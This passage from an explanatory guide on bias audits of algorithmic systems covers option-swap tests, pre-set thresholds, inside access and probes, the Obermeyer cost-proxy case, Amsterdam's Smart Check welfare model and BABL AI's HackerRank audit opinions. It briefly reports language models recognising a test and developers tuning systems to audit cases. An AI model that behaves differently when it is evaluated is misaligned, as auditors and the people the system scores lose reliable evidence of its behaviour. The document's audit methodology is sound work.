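Swapping the options changed between 0 and 72.6 percent of answers, depending on the model and the category of question. Repeating the test with the options in the same order changed only 0.52 percent of answers, so random variation can't explain the difference. One model, Von, never changed its answer, because its designers built it to ignore the order of the options. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that buyers should require this.

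Swapping the order of inputs can also expose a false appearance of neutrality. When one model was shown pairs of sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical, it almost always answered "yes". It therefore almost always identified the stereotypical sentence when it came first and almost never when it came second. Its average across both orders was 0.50, the same as for a model with no preference.

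Overall scores concealed bias in particular categories. Each combination of a model setup and a category, such as age, disability or religion, had its own score. Of these 143 scores, 97 differed significantly from zero, and 94 of the 97 leaned towards the stereotype.

A model can also get a low score simply by declining to answer. For questions without enough information, the standard formula is:

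bias score = (1 − accuracy) × bias among the answers that name a group

Because "can't answer" counts as correct, a model that chooses it 99.5 percent of the time and follows the stereotype in every other answer would get a bias score of only 0.5 out of 100. Jev, a commercial model, declined at that rate and scored close to zero in most categories, but its probabilities were less neutral. When asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it assigned 64 percent to "can't answer", 36 percent to the judge and 0 to the cook. If an employer gives the model no way to decline, that preference might affect decisions, so an auditor should check the probabilities as well as the final answers.

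### Choosing thresholds before seeing the results

After measuring a difference, the auditor has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for software that ranks applicants against a job description. Most of the team works at ManpowerGroup, a staffing company.

The researchers used language models to write neutral résumés and then nine variants of each, with different signals of sex, origin, age, distance from work, language or disability. They included unqualified candidates because a system can also discriminate by promoting weak applicants from a favoured group. In a worked example with five jobs and 100 candidates, a typical ranking program compared each résumé with the job description. The researchers calculated nine metrics for the neutral version and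 each variant. They classified 86 of the 90 results as "pass", four as "investigate" and none as "fail".

Three of the four concerned the general quality of the ranking, and one of those three was for the neutral résumés, so it had nothing to do with bias. The fourth involved a variant that changed the candidate from a younger man without a disability, as in the neutral version, to an older woman with one. The average score hardly changed, but candidates moved an average of 5.3 places in a ranking of 100, just over the limit of 5.

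The result can't identify a cause, because every variant changed at least two signals. A more serious flaw is that the method ranks candidates only against others with the same variant, so older women with disabilities compete only with one another. If the software took 0.015 off all their scores, their order would stay the same and the eight metrics based on rank would match those of the neutral version. The ninth metric, the average change in score, would also pass, because the limit is 0.02. In a real pool, the same penalty could push these women below other applicants. Yashwant and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and say it needs repeated trials before anyone relies on such results.

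Their treatment of thresholds is more useful. They define two sets, a strict one for researchers and regulators and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers who see only the verdict. For example, the relaxed set might allow an average score change of 0.04, while the strict set allows 0.02. The auditor must fix both sets before running the test, label them as policy choices where no law dictates them, and report them together.

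These rules are meant to prevent what the paper calls "threshold-shopping", adjusting the limits after seeing the results until the report shows the desired verdict. Raising the limit on rank changes from 5 to 5.5 places would have turned the fourth finding into a pass, and readers of the report could not have noticed. Having two sets of limits also makes it tempting to quote only the relaxed one. A promise to choose thresholds in advance is hard to check unless the auditor deposits a dated plan with someone outside the company.

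Auditors can also search until they find bias. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, gave AI agents personas of different races, genders and political views and had them make everyday decisions. If a scenario produced no significant difference, a language model could write up to three replacements. With four tries at the 5 percent significance level, an unbiased system has up to a 19 percent chance of a false alarm, which would mean up to about 150 false alarms in the 804 combinations they tested. They kept 506 cases, so chance can't explain most of them. But as Alexander and colleagues say, a collection built this way shows where bias can occur, not how often.

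## Inspecting the model, its training data and the organisation (level 4)

An altered-input test can show that a hiring screen gives lower scores to applications with women's names, but not why. A Level 4 auditor can look for the reason by examining the code, training data and internal documents, questioning staff, and training new versions of the model.

### What an auditor can do inside

The auditor can check what the model learned to predict. For example, pymetrics trained models by comparing an employer's chosen staff with past players of its games, but it had no record that those players were bad at the job. A model trained this way learns what distinguishes the employer's staff from other players, which may include traits that helped people get hired but don't help them do the work. An auditor who can only submit cases sees the scores and has to guess what the model learned.

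With the formula and the data, the auditor can trace a gap to particular inputs. Suppose a screen's score is a weighted sum of results from several games. Each game then contributes its weight times the difference between two groups' average results, and these contributions add up to the gap between the groups' average scores. If a risk-taking game has a weight of 0.5, and group A averages 30 points to group B's 22, that game contributes 4 points to the gap. If the whole gap is 5 points, the auditor can focus on that game, check whether it predicts good work, and retrain the model without it. Other inputs may then produce much of the same gap, as happened when Gaebler and colleagues removed names and colleges from teaching applications and the gaps hardly changed.

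The auditor can also confirm that the audited model is the one in use. A vendor might submit a carefully tuned version and sell another, or update the model a week after the audit. To check, the auditor can compare the hash of the audited model with that of the model on the live server. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. The auditor can also run a sample of logged applications through the audited model and see whether the scores match those in the log.

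Internal test results save auditors effort and can reveal problems the developer already knows about. Casper and colleagues point out that auditors who know what the developer has tested can concentrate on what it hasn't. Cen and Alur cite Facebook, whose news feed around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower.

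Staff can explain things that no file records, such as who chose the employees whose gameplay trained the model, why the cut-off for one job is stricter than for another, and what recruiters do when they disagree with a score. Their answers are weaker evidence than code because people forget and have reasons to defend their work. The auditor should therefore check them against documents or data where possible.

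### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. No practical number of queries can rule out a failure, because a system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors write the queries themselves, so their assumptions shape what they find. A developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Even when querying reveals a problem, it gives the auditor little information about how to repair it.

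With inside access, an auditor can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside a neural network as it processes a case. Casper and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no probe can predict from the model's internal state whether the user is liberal or conservative, this is stronger evidence against such tailoring than identical answers would be. An auditor could use the same test to check whether a résumé screener represents an applicant's sex. A successful probe proves less, because a model can represent a fact without using it. Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are still imperfect.

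Cen and Alur ask what each kind of access could establish by itself. An auditor who has only the training data can't determine how the system behaves, because the same data can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, a phenomenon known as model multiplicity. The same is true of an auditor who has only the training procedure or the model's design. An auditor needs the finished model to determine how the system behaves, so they conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query it.

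They add that queries reveal little about the vendor's technology, work before launch, and allow one standard test to cover many different systems. They also argue that queries suit software better than people, because a hiring manager who knows about an audit can misreport how they would treat an application, while a model can answer thousands of test cases in the same way as real ones. This last claim is too strong for language models that recognise a test, as Vohra and Ravikiran's models did when shown four copies of one application.

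The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or reasons, and they agree with Casper and colleagues, whom they cite, that deeper access can be more useful for fixing a fault. The papers differ over how much access auditors should get by default. Cen and Alur would begin with queries and add whatever access the audit question requires, and they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary. Casper and colleagues would give auditors deep access whenever the stakes are high enough to warrant close scrutiny, and they worry that audits based on queries will become the accepted norm because companies prefer them.

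Cen and Alur are right about the minimum for bias audits, but the most important addition is usually information about the target and the data. The advanced tools that Casper and colleagues describe are mainly for large neural networks, whereas many systems that score people are simple formulas with a few dozen inputs.

Cen and Alur also explain that the burden of proof affects how much access a company gives. If an auditor presumes that a system complies unless the evidence shows otherwise, the company gains by handing over as little as possible. If the auditor presumes that the system does not comply, the company has to supply enough evidence to overturn that presumption, and may volunteer access it would otherwise refuse. A regulator could presume non-compliance for high-stakes systems without writing detailed access rules for each one.

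### Secrecy, security and privacy

Companies object that inside access could leak trade secrets, and a leaked model could also help people who want to misuse or game it. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The technical one is an interface that lets the auditor run any analysis while the model stays on the company's servers. In one version, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the company runs them on the real ones. Such interfaces are hard to design because some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the model.

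The physical safeguard against leaks is a secure room at the company's offices. Nuclear inspection provides a precedent for on-site work, as the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. The legal safeguards come from financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses, common professional standards and rules on conflicts of interest bind the auditor. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own engineers may be a greater risk than its auditors, since competitors regularly recruit those engineers.

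Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a simple model's formula from auditors who can already query the model. If a score is a weighted sum of 64 features, it has 64 weights and one constant. Anyone who can set the features and see exact scores can work out all 65 numbers from 65 well-chosen queries. A vendor that allows unlimited queries to such a model can still keep its data and documents secret, but not the formula.

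Confidentiality terms can also limit what the public learns from an audit. A clause that stops an auditor from revealing source code is reasonable, but HireVue's non-disclosure agreement covered the audit report itself. A contract can instead list the technical details that must stay secret and leave the auditor free to publish the rates, methods and conclusions.

Personal data are a harder problem because the people in the records never agreed to the audit. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, used a version of the mock-data approach to examine a welfare model in Amsterdam. According to their *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city gave them the code and the model but could not legally share applicants' records. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for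 eight demographic characteristics.

The work took eight months and required the journalists to trust the city, which could have supplied false numbers. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely matched unpublished internal reports. But when the city reran parts of its analysis, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data, and some figures differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding would explain. An auditor who relies on this arrangement should ask for the exact code, data version and random settings behind every table before the analysis begins.

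### When the target is wrong

The best-known case of a wrong target is the medical software that used predicted costs as a proxy for need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues exposed the problem in 2019 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They worked with a large academic hospital and had no contact with the software's maker until they had finished. They didn't need the maker's code because they had the scores, the insurance data the software used to calculate them, and the outcomes, and they knew the software predicted medical costs.

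The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The model that scored their risk did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its extra-care programme, which offered dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme.

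The software looked fair when judged by its own target, cost. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But patients with the same score were not equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. In the hospital's records, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a model that predicted costs accurately had to underestimate how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, mistrust and discrimination all contribute to the lower spending.

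They estimated the effect on selection in two ways, which people often confuse. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase measures the disparity. No hospital could have achieved it with a prediction model, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions in the year the software was trying to predict.

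For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, each to predict a different target, and tested them on patients not used in training. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic conditions.

Human review had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the most predicted conditions would have made it 26.9 percent.

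The maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84 percent. Querying the software with altered inputs would probably have missed the problem, because the software did not use race as an input and would have given the same score to two patients who differed only in race.

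### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Building the new models in that study is an example of searching for a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The auditor first writes down the purpose, a measure of performance and the largest acceptable drop in performance. The auditor then trains many versions that differ in the target, the inputs, the weight given to each training case, the type of model or the cut-off. After measuring each version's performance and disparity on people who were not in the training data, the auditor chooses the version with the smallest disparity among those that perform well enough.

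Obermeyer and colleagues' results show that the choice of performance measure can determine the outcome. Each row is one model, and the columns show what its top 3 percent of patients accounted for.

| Model's target | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
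| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the target from total costs to chronic conditions makes the model about a quarter worse at finding expensive patients but about 40 percent better at finding sick ones. A hospital could reasonably reject the switch if its purpose is to find expensive patients, but there is no trade-off if its purpose is to find sick ones. The avoidable-cost model is better than the total-cost model on both of the other measures, and the programme existed largely to prevent medical emergencies. An auditor who let the vendor define performance as accuracy on the vendor's own target would have missed the better models.

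There is no agreed figure for how much accuracy an organisation must give up. Under the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, employers should prefer the procedure with less adverse impact among those that are "substantially equally valid", but the guidelines give no numerical threshold. An auditor can set a tolerance before the search, such as one percentage point, and explain what losing a point of accuracy would mean in practice. The tolerance should at least exceed the margin of error, because a smaller difference could be due to chance.

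Model multiplicity is the reason to expect such searches to succeed. If many models are about equally accurate but treat groups differently, a developer who tried only one had no particular reason to choose the one with the larger gap. The search can also require little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a tool the researchers tried on the health-cost problem. They report that 1,024 patient records, 3 percent of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets.

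One limit on the search, however, is that a group's selection rate can differ from its base rate by no more than the share of decisions that are wrong. Suppose 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B are qualified, and a screen must decide correctly for at least 95 percent of people in each group. It has to select at least 45 percent of group A and at most 35 percent of group B, so the impact ratio can't exceed 0.78 whatever model the auditor finds. If the screen may be wrong for up to 10 percent of people in each group, the selection rates can be equal. A search can therefore narrow the gap further when the existing system is inaccurate, as most systems that predict human behaviour are. Changing the target can also change the base rates.

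Chance can make a search look more successful than it was. Suppose an auditor tests 100 models on 500 people per group, and every model has a true impact ratio of 0.75, with selection rates of 60 and 45 percent. If the sampling errors were independent, the best of the 100 would appear to have a ratio of about 0.87. Models tested on the same people share much of their error, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but the auditor should still check the best model on fresh data. An unsuccessful search shows only that the auditor found no alternative among the targets, inputs and methods tried, and the report should list these.

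### A confirmed constraint and unequal results

The cooperative audit of pymetrics by Wilson and colleagues shows how a correct finding from inside a company can still mislead. The company said it adjusted each model during training so that no group's pass rate fell too far below another's. Wilson and colleagues inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues later analysed records that cover the period of the audit and found adverse impact on Black applicants at about one in ten of the positions they tested.

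Both findings can be true, because a developer can enforce a constraint only on the people whose data it has during training, and real applicants may differ from them. Suppose a model passes 70 percent of people who play boldly and 40 percent of those who play cautiously.

| | Bold players in group A | Bold players in group B | Pass rate, group A | Pass rate, group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
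| Training data | 60% | 50% | 58% | 55% | 0.95 |
| One employer's applicants | 80% | 30% | 64% | 49% | 0.77 |

The model is the same in both rows and treats every bold player alike, but the employer attracts a different mix of people from each group. Nobody has shown that this happened at pymetrics. Some models may also have met the constraint by luck in a small test sample, or employers may have asked for changes to the standard process.

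Seven models are also a small sample. If one model in ten had a problem, an auditor who picked seven at random would find no problem nearly half the time. Wilson and colleagues were auditing the company's process, and reading the code is better evidence about that than sampling models. They stated that they had not examined real applicants. Their audit supports the claim that pymetrics kept its promise about training, but not the claim that its clients' applicants passed at similar rates. To support the second claim, an auditor would have had to run each employer's applicants through the model or wait for the decision records.

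### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam went further than most organisations in testing a system before launch. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would decide which applications for welfare benefits to send to investigators. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

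Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated Amsterdam's welfare AI project. Their account, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), rests on unusually full access. Amsterdam complied at once, whereas Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get such material in other cases and spent two years pursuing the data, model and code behind a similar system in Rotterdam.

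#### Consultation and first tests

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. Comments from the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

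The city then ran the model on applications from the previous year and had staff reinvestigate those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
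| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row shows a bias in favour of non-Dutch applicants, and the other rows show a bias in favour of Dutch ones. The city chose the second measure because it reasoned that each group should bear an equal share of needless investigations. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. Few organisations test their existing process this way, so most can't tell whether a new system makes matters worse.

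To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. In the usual version of this technique, the weights remove the statistical link between group and outcome. Suppose the data contain 500 Western applicants, of whom 200 merited investigation, and 500 non-Western applicants, of whom 300 did. With no link, 250 applicants in each group would have merited investigation. Each Western case that merited investigation counts as 250/200, or 1.25 cases, and each such non-Western case as 250/300, or 0.83. Among the cases that did not merit investigation, each Western case counts as 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25.

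After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants were about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city didn't test for a gap between parents and other applicants. Parents were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the correction widened that gap.

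#### The pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that were worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. In November the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project, which had cost roughly €500,000 in addition to Deloitte's fee of €35,000.

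The training data explains part of the failure. More than half of its cases merited investigation, because caseworkers had already picked out those in the data as suspicious, while in ordinary practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. The figures in the table imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants merited investigation. If only 7 percent had, and the model had kept the same error rates, 89 percent of its flags for this group would have been wrong instead of 40 percent. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags.

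The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A fall in the share of applicants who merited investigation would, if anything, have made the corrected model look biased against non-Dutch applicants again, because fewer of them could have been wrongly flagged in the earlier data. The applicants may have changed, or the investigators may have judged live cases differently. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation.

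Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, z would be only 1.4. With the same relative difference but higher rates, 20 percent of the men and 24.4 percent of the women, z would be 2.1. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and he wanted another 12 months of tests. That would have been reasonable if the tests had no consequences, but these applicants faced real investigations.

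The city went back to its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that this decision also had biased results. He is right that the fair comparison is with the existing process. However, the model could no longer be called more accurate, and the comparison was never the main issue for the Participation Council, because it thought the old process was discriminatory too.

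In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can really be determined only after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this, because the pilot revealed biases that earlier tests had not. But the city could have learned much of what the pilot showed without harming anyone by running the corrected model silently on new applications while caseworkers made the decisions. Investigators could then have checked a random sample of all applications, including those nobody flagged.

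### When to audit again

The city last changed the system's Algorithm Register entry in September 2025, two years after the pilot. The entry still included the claim of more equal treatment, alongside a note that the system is out of use. An audit result describes one version of a system, used on particular people during a particular period, so it needs a date and an expiry condition.

Laws mostly time audits and assessments by the calendar or by changes to the system. In Cen and Alur's 2024 comparison, New York City requires a bias audit every year, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest platforms. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Canada requires departments to review their impact assessments on a schedule and whenever the system changes. A yearly audit in June won't catch a faulty July update until the next summer.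 A rule based only on modifications won't trigger a new assessment when the applicants change but the model stays the same.

The cases above suggest a wider set of triggers:

| Event | Why the last result may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains or corrects the model | A gain for one group can be a loss for another, as it was for parents in Amsterdam |
| The user changes the cut-off or the instructions | Either can change which group does better |
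| A new employer, job or region starts using the system | Its applicants may differ from those in the training data |
| The outcome becomes rarer or more common | The same error rates produce a different share of wrong decisions |
| Staff change how they record outcomes | The audit no longer measures the same errors |
| A group's selection rate leaves a range fixed in advance | Something has changed, even if nobody knows what |

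The last trigger requires continuous monitoring, which a company can automate at Level 1 or 2 and follow up with a deeper audit when the figures change. A company that tests an unbiased system every month at the 5 percent significance level, using new applicants each time, has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the significance level to about 0.4 percent for each test reduces the yearly chance to 5 percent, but the company will then take longer to notice a real change.

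## Writing and reading the auditor's opinion

Most people who rely on an audit see only the auditor's opinion, not the evidence behind it. The opinion is the auditor's signed conclusion about a particular claim, which is often narrower than readers expect. For example, an auditor can conclude that a vendor calculated its impact ratios properly without concluding that the vendor's tool is fair.

### The criterion audit

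*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Khoa Lam and colleagues, describes a procedure for reaching such an opinion, called a criterion audit. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets all of a set of published criteria that come from a law or standard. All six authors work for BABL AI, which has sold audits using this method since 2022 under New York City's Local Law 144.

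The criteria have to be specific enough for evidence to show whether a company meets them, such as "the company shall define which outcome counts as favourable" rather than "the tool shall be fair". Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for the New York law. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, three cover whether someone at the company is responsible for the risk of bias, and three cover whether the company has assessed that risk. The law requires only the calculation, but they think an auditor can't trust the numbers without knowing how the company made its choices. For example, if a company's risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results, the auditor should ask whether "selected" ought to mean appearing on that page.

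The auditor first scopes the audit, using interviews or a questionnaire to learn what the tool does and how people use it. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view and asks for more where the documents fall short. Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for instance by reading message logs or watching an employee rerun a calculation. The auditor then drafts a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may read the draft to correct factual errors before the auditor publishes the report. Last, the auditor issues a certificate recording whether the system passed or failed.

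### Who tests and who vouches

An auditor can run the bias tests (direct assessment) or check tests that the company ran (indirect verification). Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification, partly because auditors who design a test and then vouch for it are judging their own work. Indirect verification is also cheaper for a company with hundreds of algorithms, since the auditor reviews documents that the company's staff have already produced.

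The drawback is that the company chooses the data, runs the code and decides what to submit. Lam and colleagues concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. In *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools*, a case study on the UK government's website, BABL AI admits that companies can "lie, hide problems, or modify testing results in ways we can't detect".

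### The opinion on HackerRank's plagiarism detector

HackerRank sells online programming tests that employers give to job candidates. Its plagiarism detector follows how a candidate's code develops during the test and flags people who may have had outside help. The employer can then replay the session and decide whether the candidate moves forward.

Shea Brown of BABL AI signed the opinion on HackerRank's plagiarism detector in July 2024. According to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024), HackerRank ran the tests itself in May 2023, on data from November 2022 to February 2023. HackerRank had no self-reported race or sex data for the candidates, so it estimated both from their names with open-source software. It counted candidates as "selected" if the detector did not flag them.

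| Group | Candidates | Not flagged ("selected") | Flagged | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1,127 | 86.0% | 14.0% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 1,184 | 83.5% | 16.5% | 0.97 |
| White | 1,797 | 77.4% | 22.6% | 0.90 |
| Black | 1,070 | 76.2% | 23.8% | 0.89 |

The ratio for women compared with men was 0.98. The published table also includes three Native American candidates, too few for a ratio. Every ratio satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the detector flagged Black candidates 1.7 times as often as Hispanic candidates. The z-score for this difference is 5.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The figures don't show how many of the flagged candidates in each group had cheated.

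BABL AI concluded that HackerRank's testing met the criteria "in all material respects". It also gave reasonable assurance that the company's statements were free from material misstatement, meaning any error or falsehood that could influence the decisions of people who rely on them. To reach this opinion, the auditors read documents, interviewed staff, watched parts of the analysis and inspected samples of the data.

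BABL AI declined to decide whether the New York law applies to the detector. It did not certify the system as "bias-free", and it listed nine characteristics, including age and disability, that HackerRank had not tested. It also warned that the race and sex labels were estimates, which limits the conclusions, but said this did not change its opinion. The warning appeared under "Emphasis of Matter", a heading financial auditors use for facts that readers should not miss.

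### What "PASS" means

The same document gives the overall result of this "bias audit" as "PASS". BABL AI was grading HackerRank's testing and oversight, though an employer who reads only that line could easily conclude that the detector treats all groups alike. For example, the criterion on statistical significance required HackerRank to use the right test, but HackerRank could pass even if the difference between groups was significant. The summary doesn't include the test's results. An impact ratio below 0.8 would not have meant automatic failure either, because the criteria allow the company to justify the disadvantage.

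The estimated labels could also hide a disparity. Suppose a detector leaves 90 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B unflagged, an impact ratio of 0.78. If the groups are equal in size and the software assigns one person in five to the wrong group, regardless of who was flagged, the measured rates become 86 and 74 percent. The ratio rises to 0.86, and the detector appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

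The published tables contain errors that a reader can find with a calculator. The ratio for Black candidates appears as 0.866, but the rates give 0.886. A second table, which combines race and sex, lists 1,621 Asian candidates with a rate of about 77 percent and 1,100 White candidates with a rate of about 84 percent. These figures are roughly the reverse of those in the first table. One table probably has the two labels swapped, so a reader can't tell which group the detector flagged more often. The second table also lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women with identical rates, although the first lists only 1,070 Black candidates in total.

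These mistakes may have been introduced when somebody copied the report onto HackerRank's help pages, and swapping the labels back would leave every ratio above 0.80. But the opinion explicitly covers the summary of results, and attaching a result to the wrong racial group is a serious error in a document meant to report results by race.

#### A test on photographs

On the same day, Brown signed an opinion on a second HackerRank product, which takes webcam pictures of candidates during a test. It flags a candidate if it finds no face in 90 percent of the pictures, more than one face in any picture, or different faces at different times. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) explains that HackerRank tested the system on FairFace, a public collection of face photographs from Flickr. The system flagged almost none of the photographs, so every impact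 ratio was 1.000 and the overall result was again "PASS".

The published rates are reasonable evidence that the software can find a face in an ordinary photograph, whatever the person's race, but weak evidence about candidates in dim rooms with cheap webcams. They cover only the first of the three checks, and single photographs can't show whether the third check would mistake one candidate for two people when the light changes. HackerRank said it used 100 images per category, but the table has 2,000 for each combination of race and sex in the collection.

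Financial auditors have four standard opinions, including a "disclaimer", in which the auditor gives no opinion and explains why. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding data. For the webcam system, BABL AI could then have given the company's governance a pass and reported insufficient evidence about real candidates.

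### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Lam and colleagues accept that the company may pay its auditor, as is normal in finance, if strict rules limit conflicts of interest. They warn that companies can shop for lenient auditors, which makes strict independence a business risk for an audit firm.

*Outsider Oversight*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, collects evidence on this problem from fields with a longer history of auditing. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund rather than by the firms they inspected. Car owners who can choose their emissions inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services, and many people believe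 the auditor's fear of losing that client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the fee. They are less sure about forcing companies to change auditors regularly, because an auditor gets to know a company's data over time, as well as its managers. Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluation organisations, also want to separate the payer from the evaluator. They propose that a second panel review disputed findings and that a common fund pay for the review.

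The company may also control the scope of the audit. HireVue, for example, decided what the consultancy ORCAA would audit. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation for just one assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models.

A company can also prepare a system or dataset for an audit so that the results do not reflect ordinary use. Auditors can guard against this mainly by drawing their own samples, checking that they are testing the version in use, and re-testing without notice. Raji and colleagues cite research in which unannounced visits to nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care than announced ones. In a study of 205 English hospitals, patients perceived the wards as cleaner during inspection periods.

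The last step is deciding whether to publish the result. BABL AI asks prospective clients about their testing before an audit starts, and advises those who are not ready. According to its opinions for HackerRank, the auditor drafts the report after the company has passed. This spares companies a pointless failure, but readers cannot tell from a collection of published passes how many companies failed, withdrew or needed several attempts. Raji and colleagues propose registering every audit in a database and releasing at least a summary, either publicly or to vetted applicants.

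### Audit-washing

In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu use "audit-washing" for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company is following laws or norms. One of their examples is a privacy assessment Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. It suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several Google services during the same period. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals instead of an outside standard.

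Even a critical audit can have little effect. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit that ended in 2020 with a harsh 89-page report. The company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals, but not all, and nobody could make it adopt them. Goodman and Trehu conclude that the auditors were independent but that the risk of audit-washing remained, because the audit had no fixed standard and no consequences for failure.

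Birhane and colleagues looked for the effects of audits in 341 academic studies and in the work of journalists, campaigners, regulators and consultants. Journalists' audits had the clearest results, such as ending the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients. The effects of work by the consultancy BABL AI were unclear, partly because consultancies publish little, so this isn't evidence that their audits change nothing. Birhane and colleagues also found that audits had more impact when they named a specific target and made specific demands.

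### Standards for auditors and protection for outsiders

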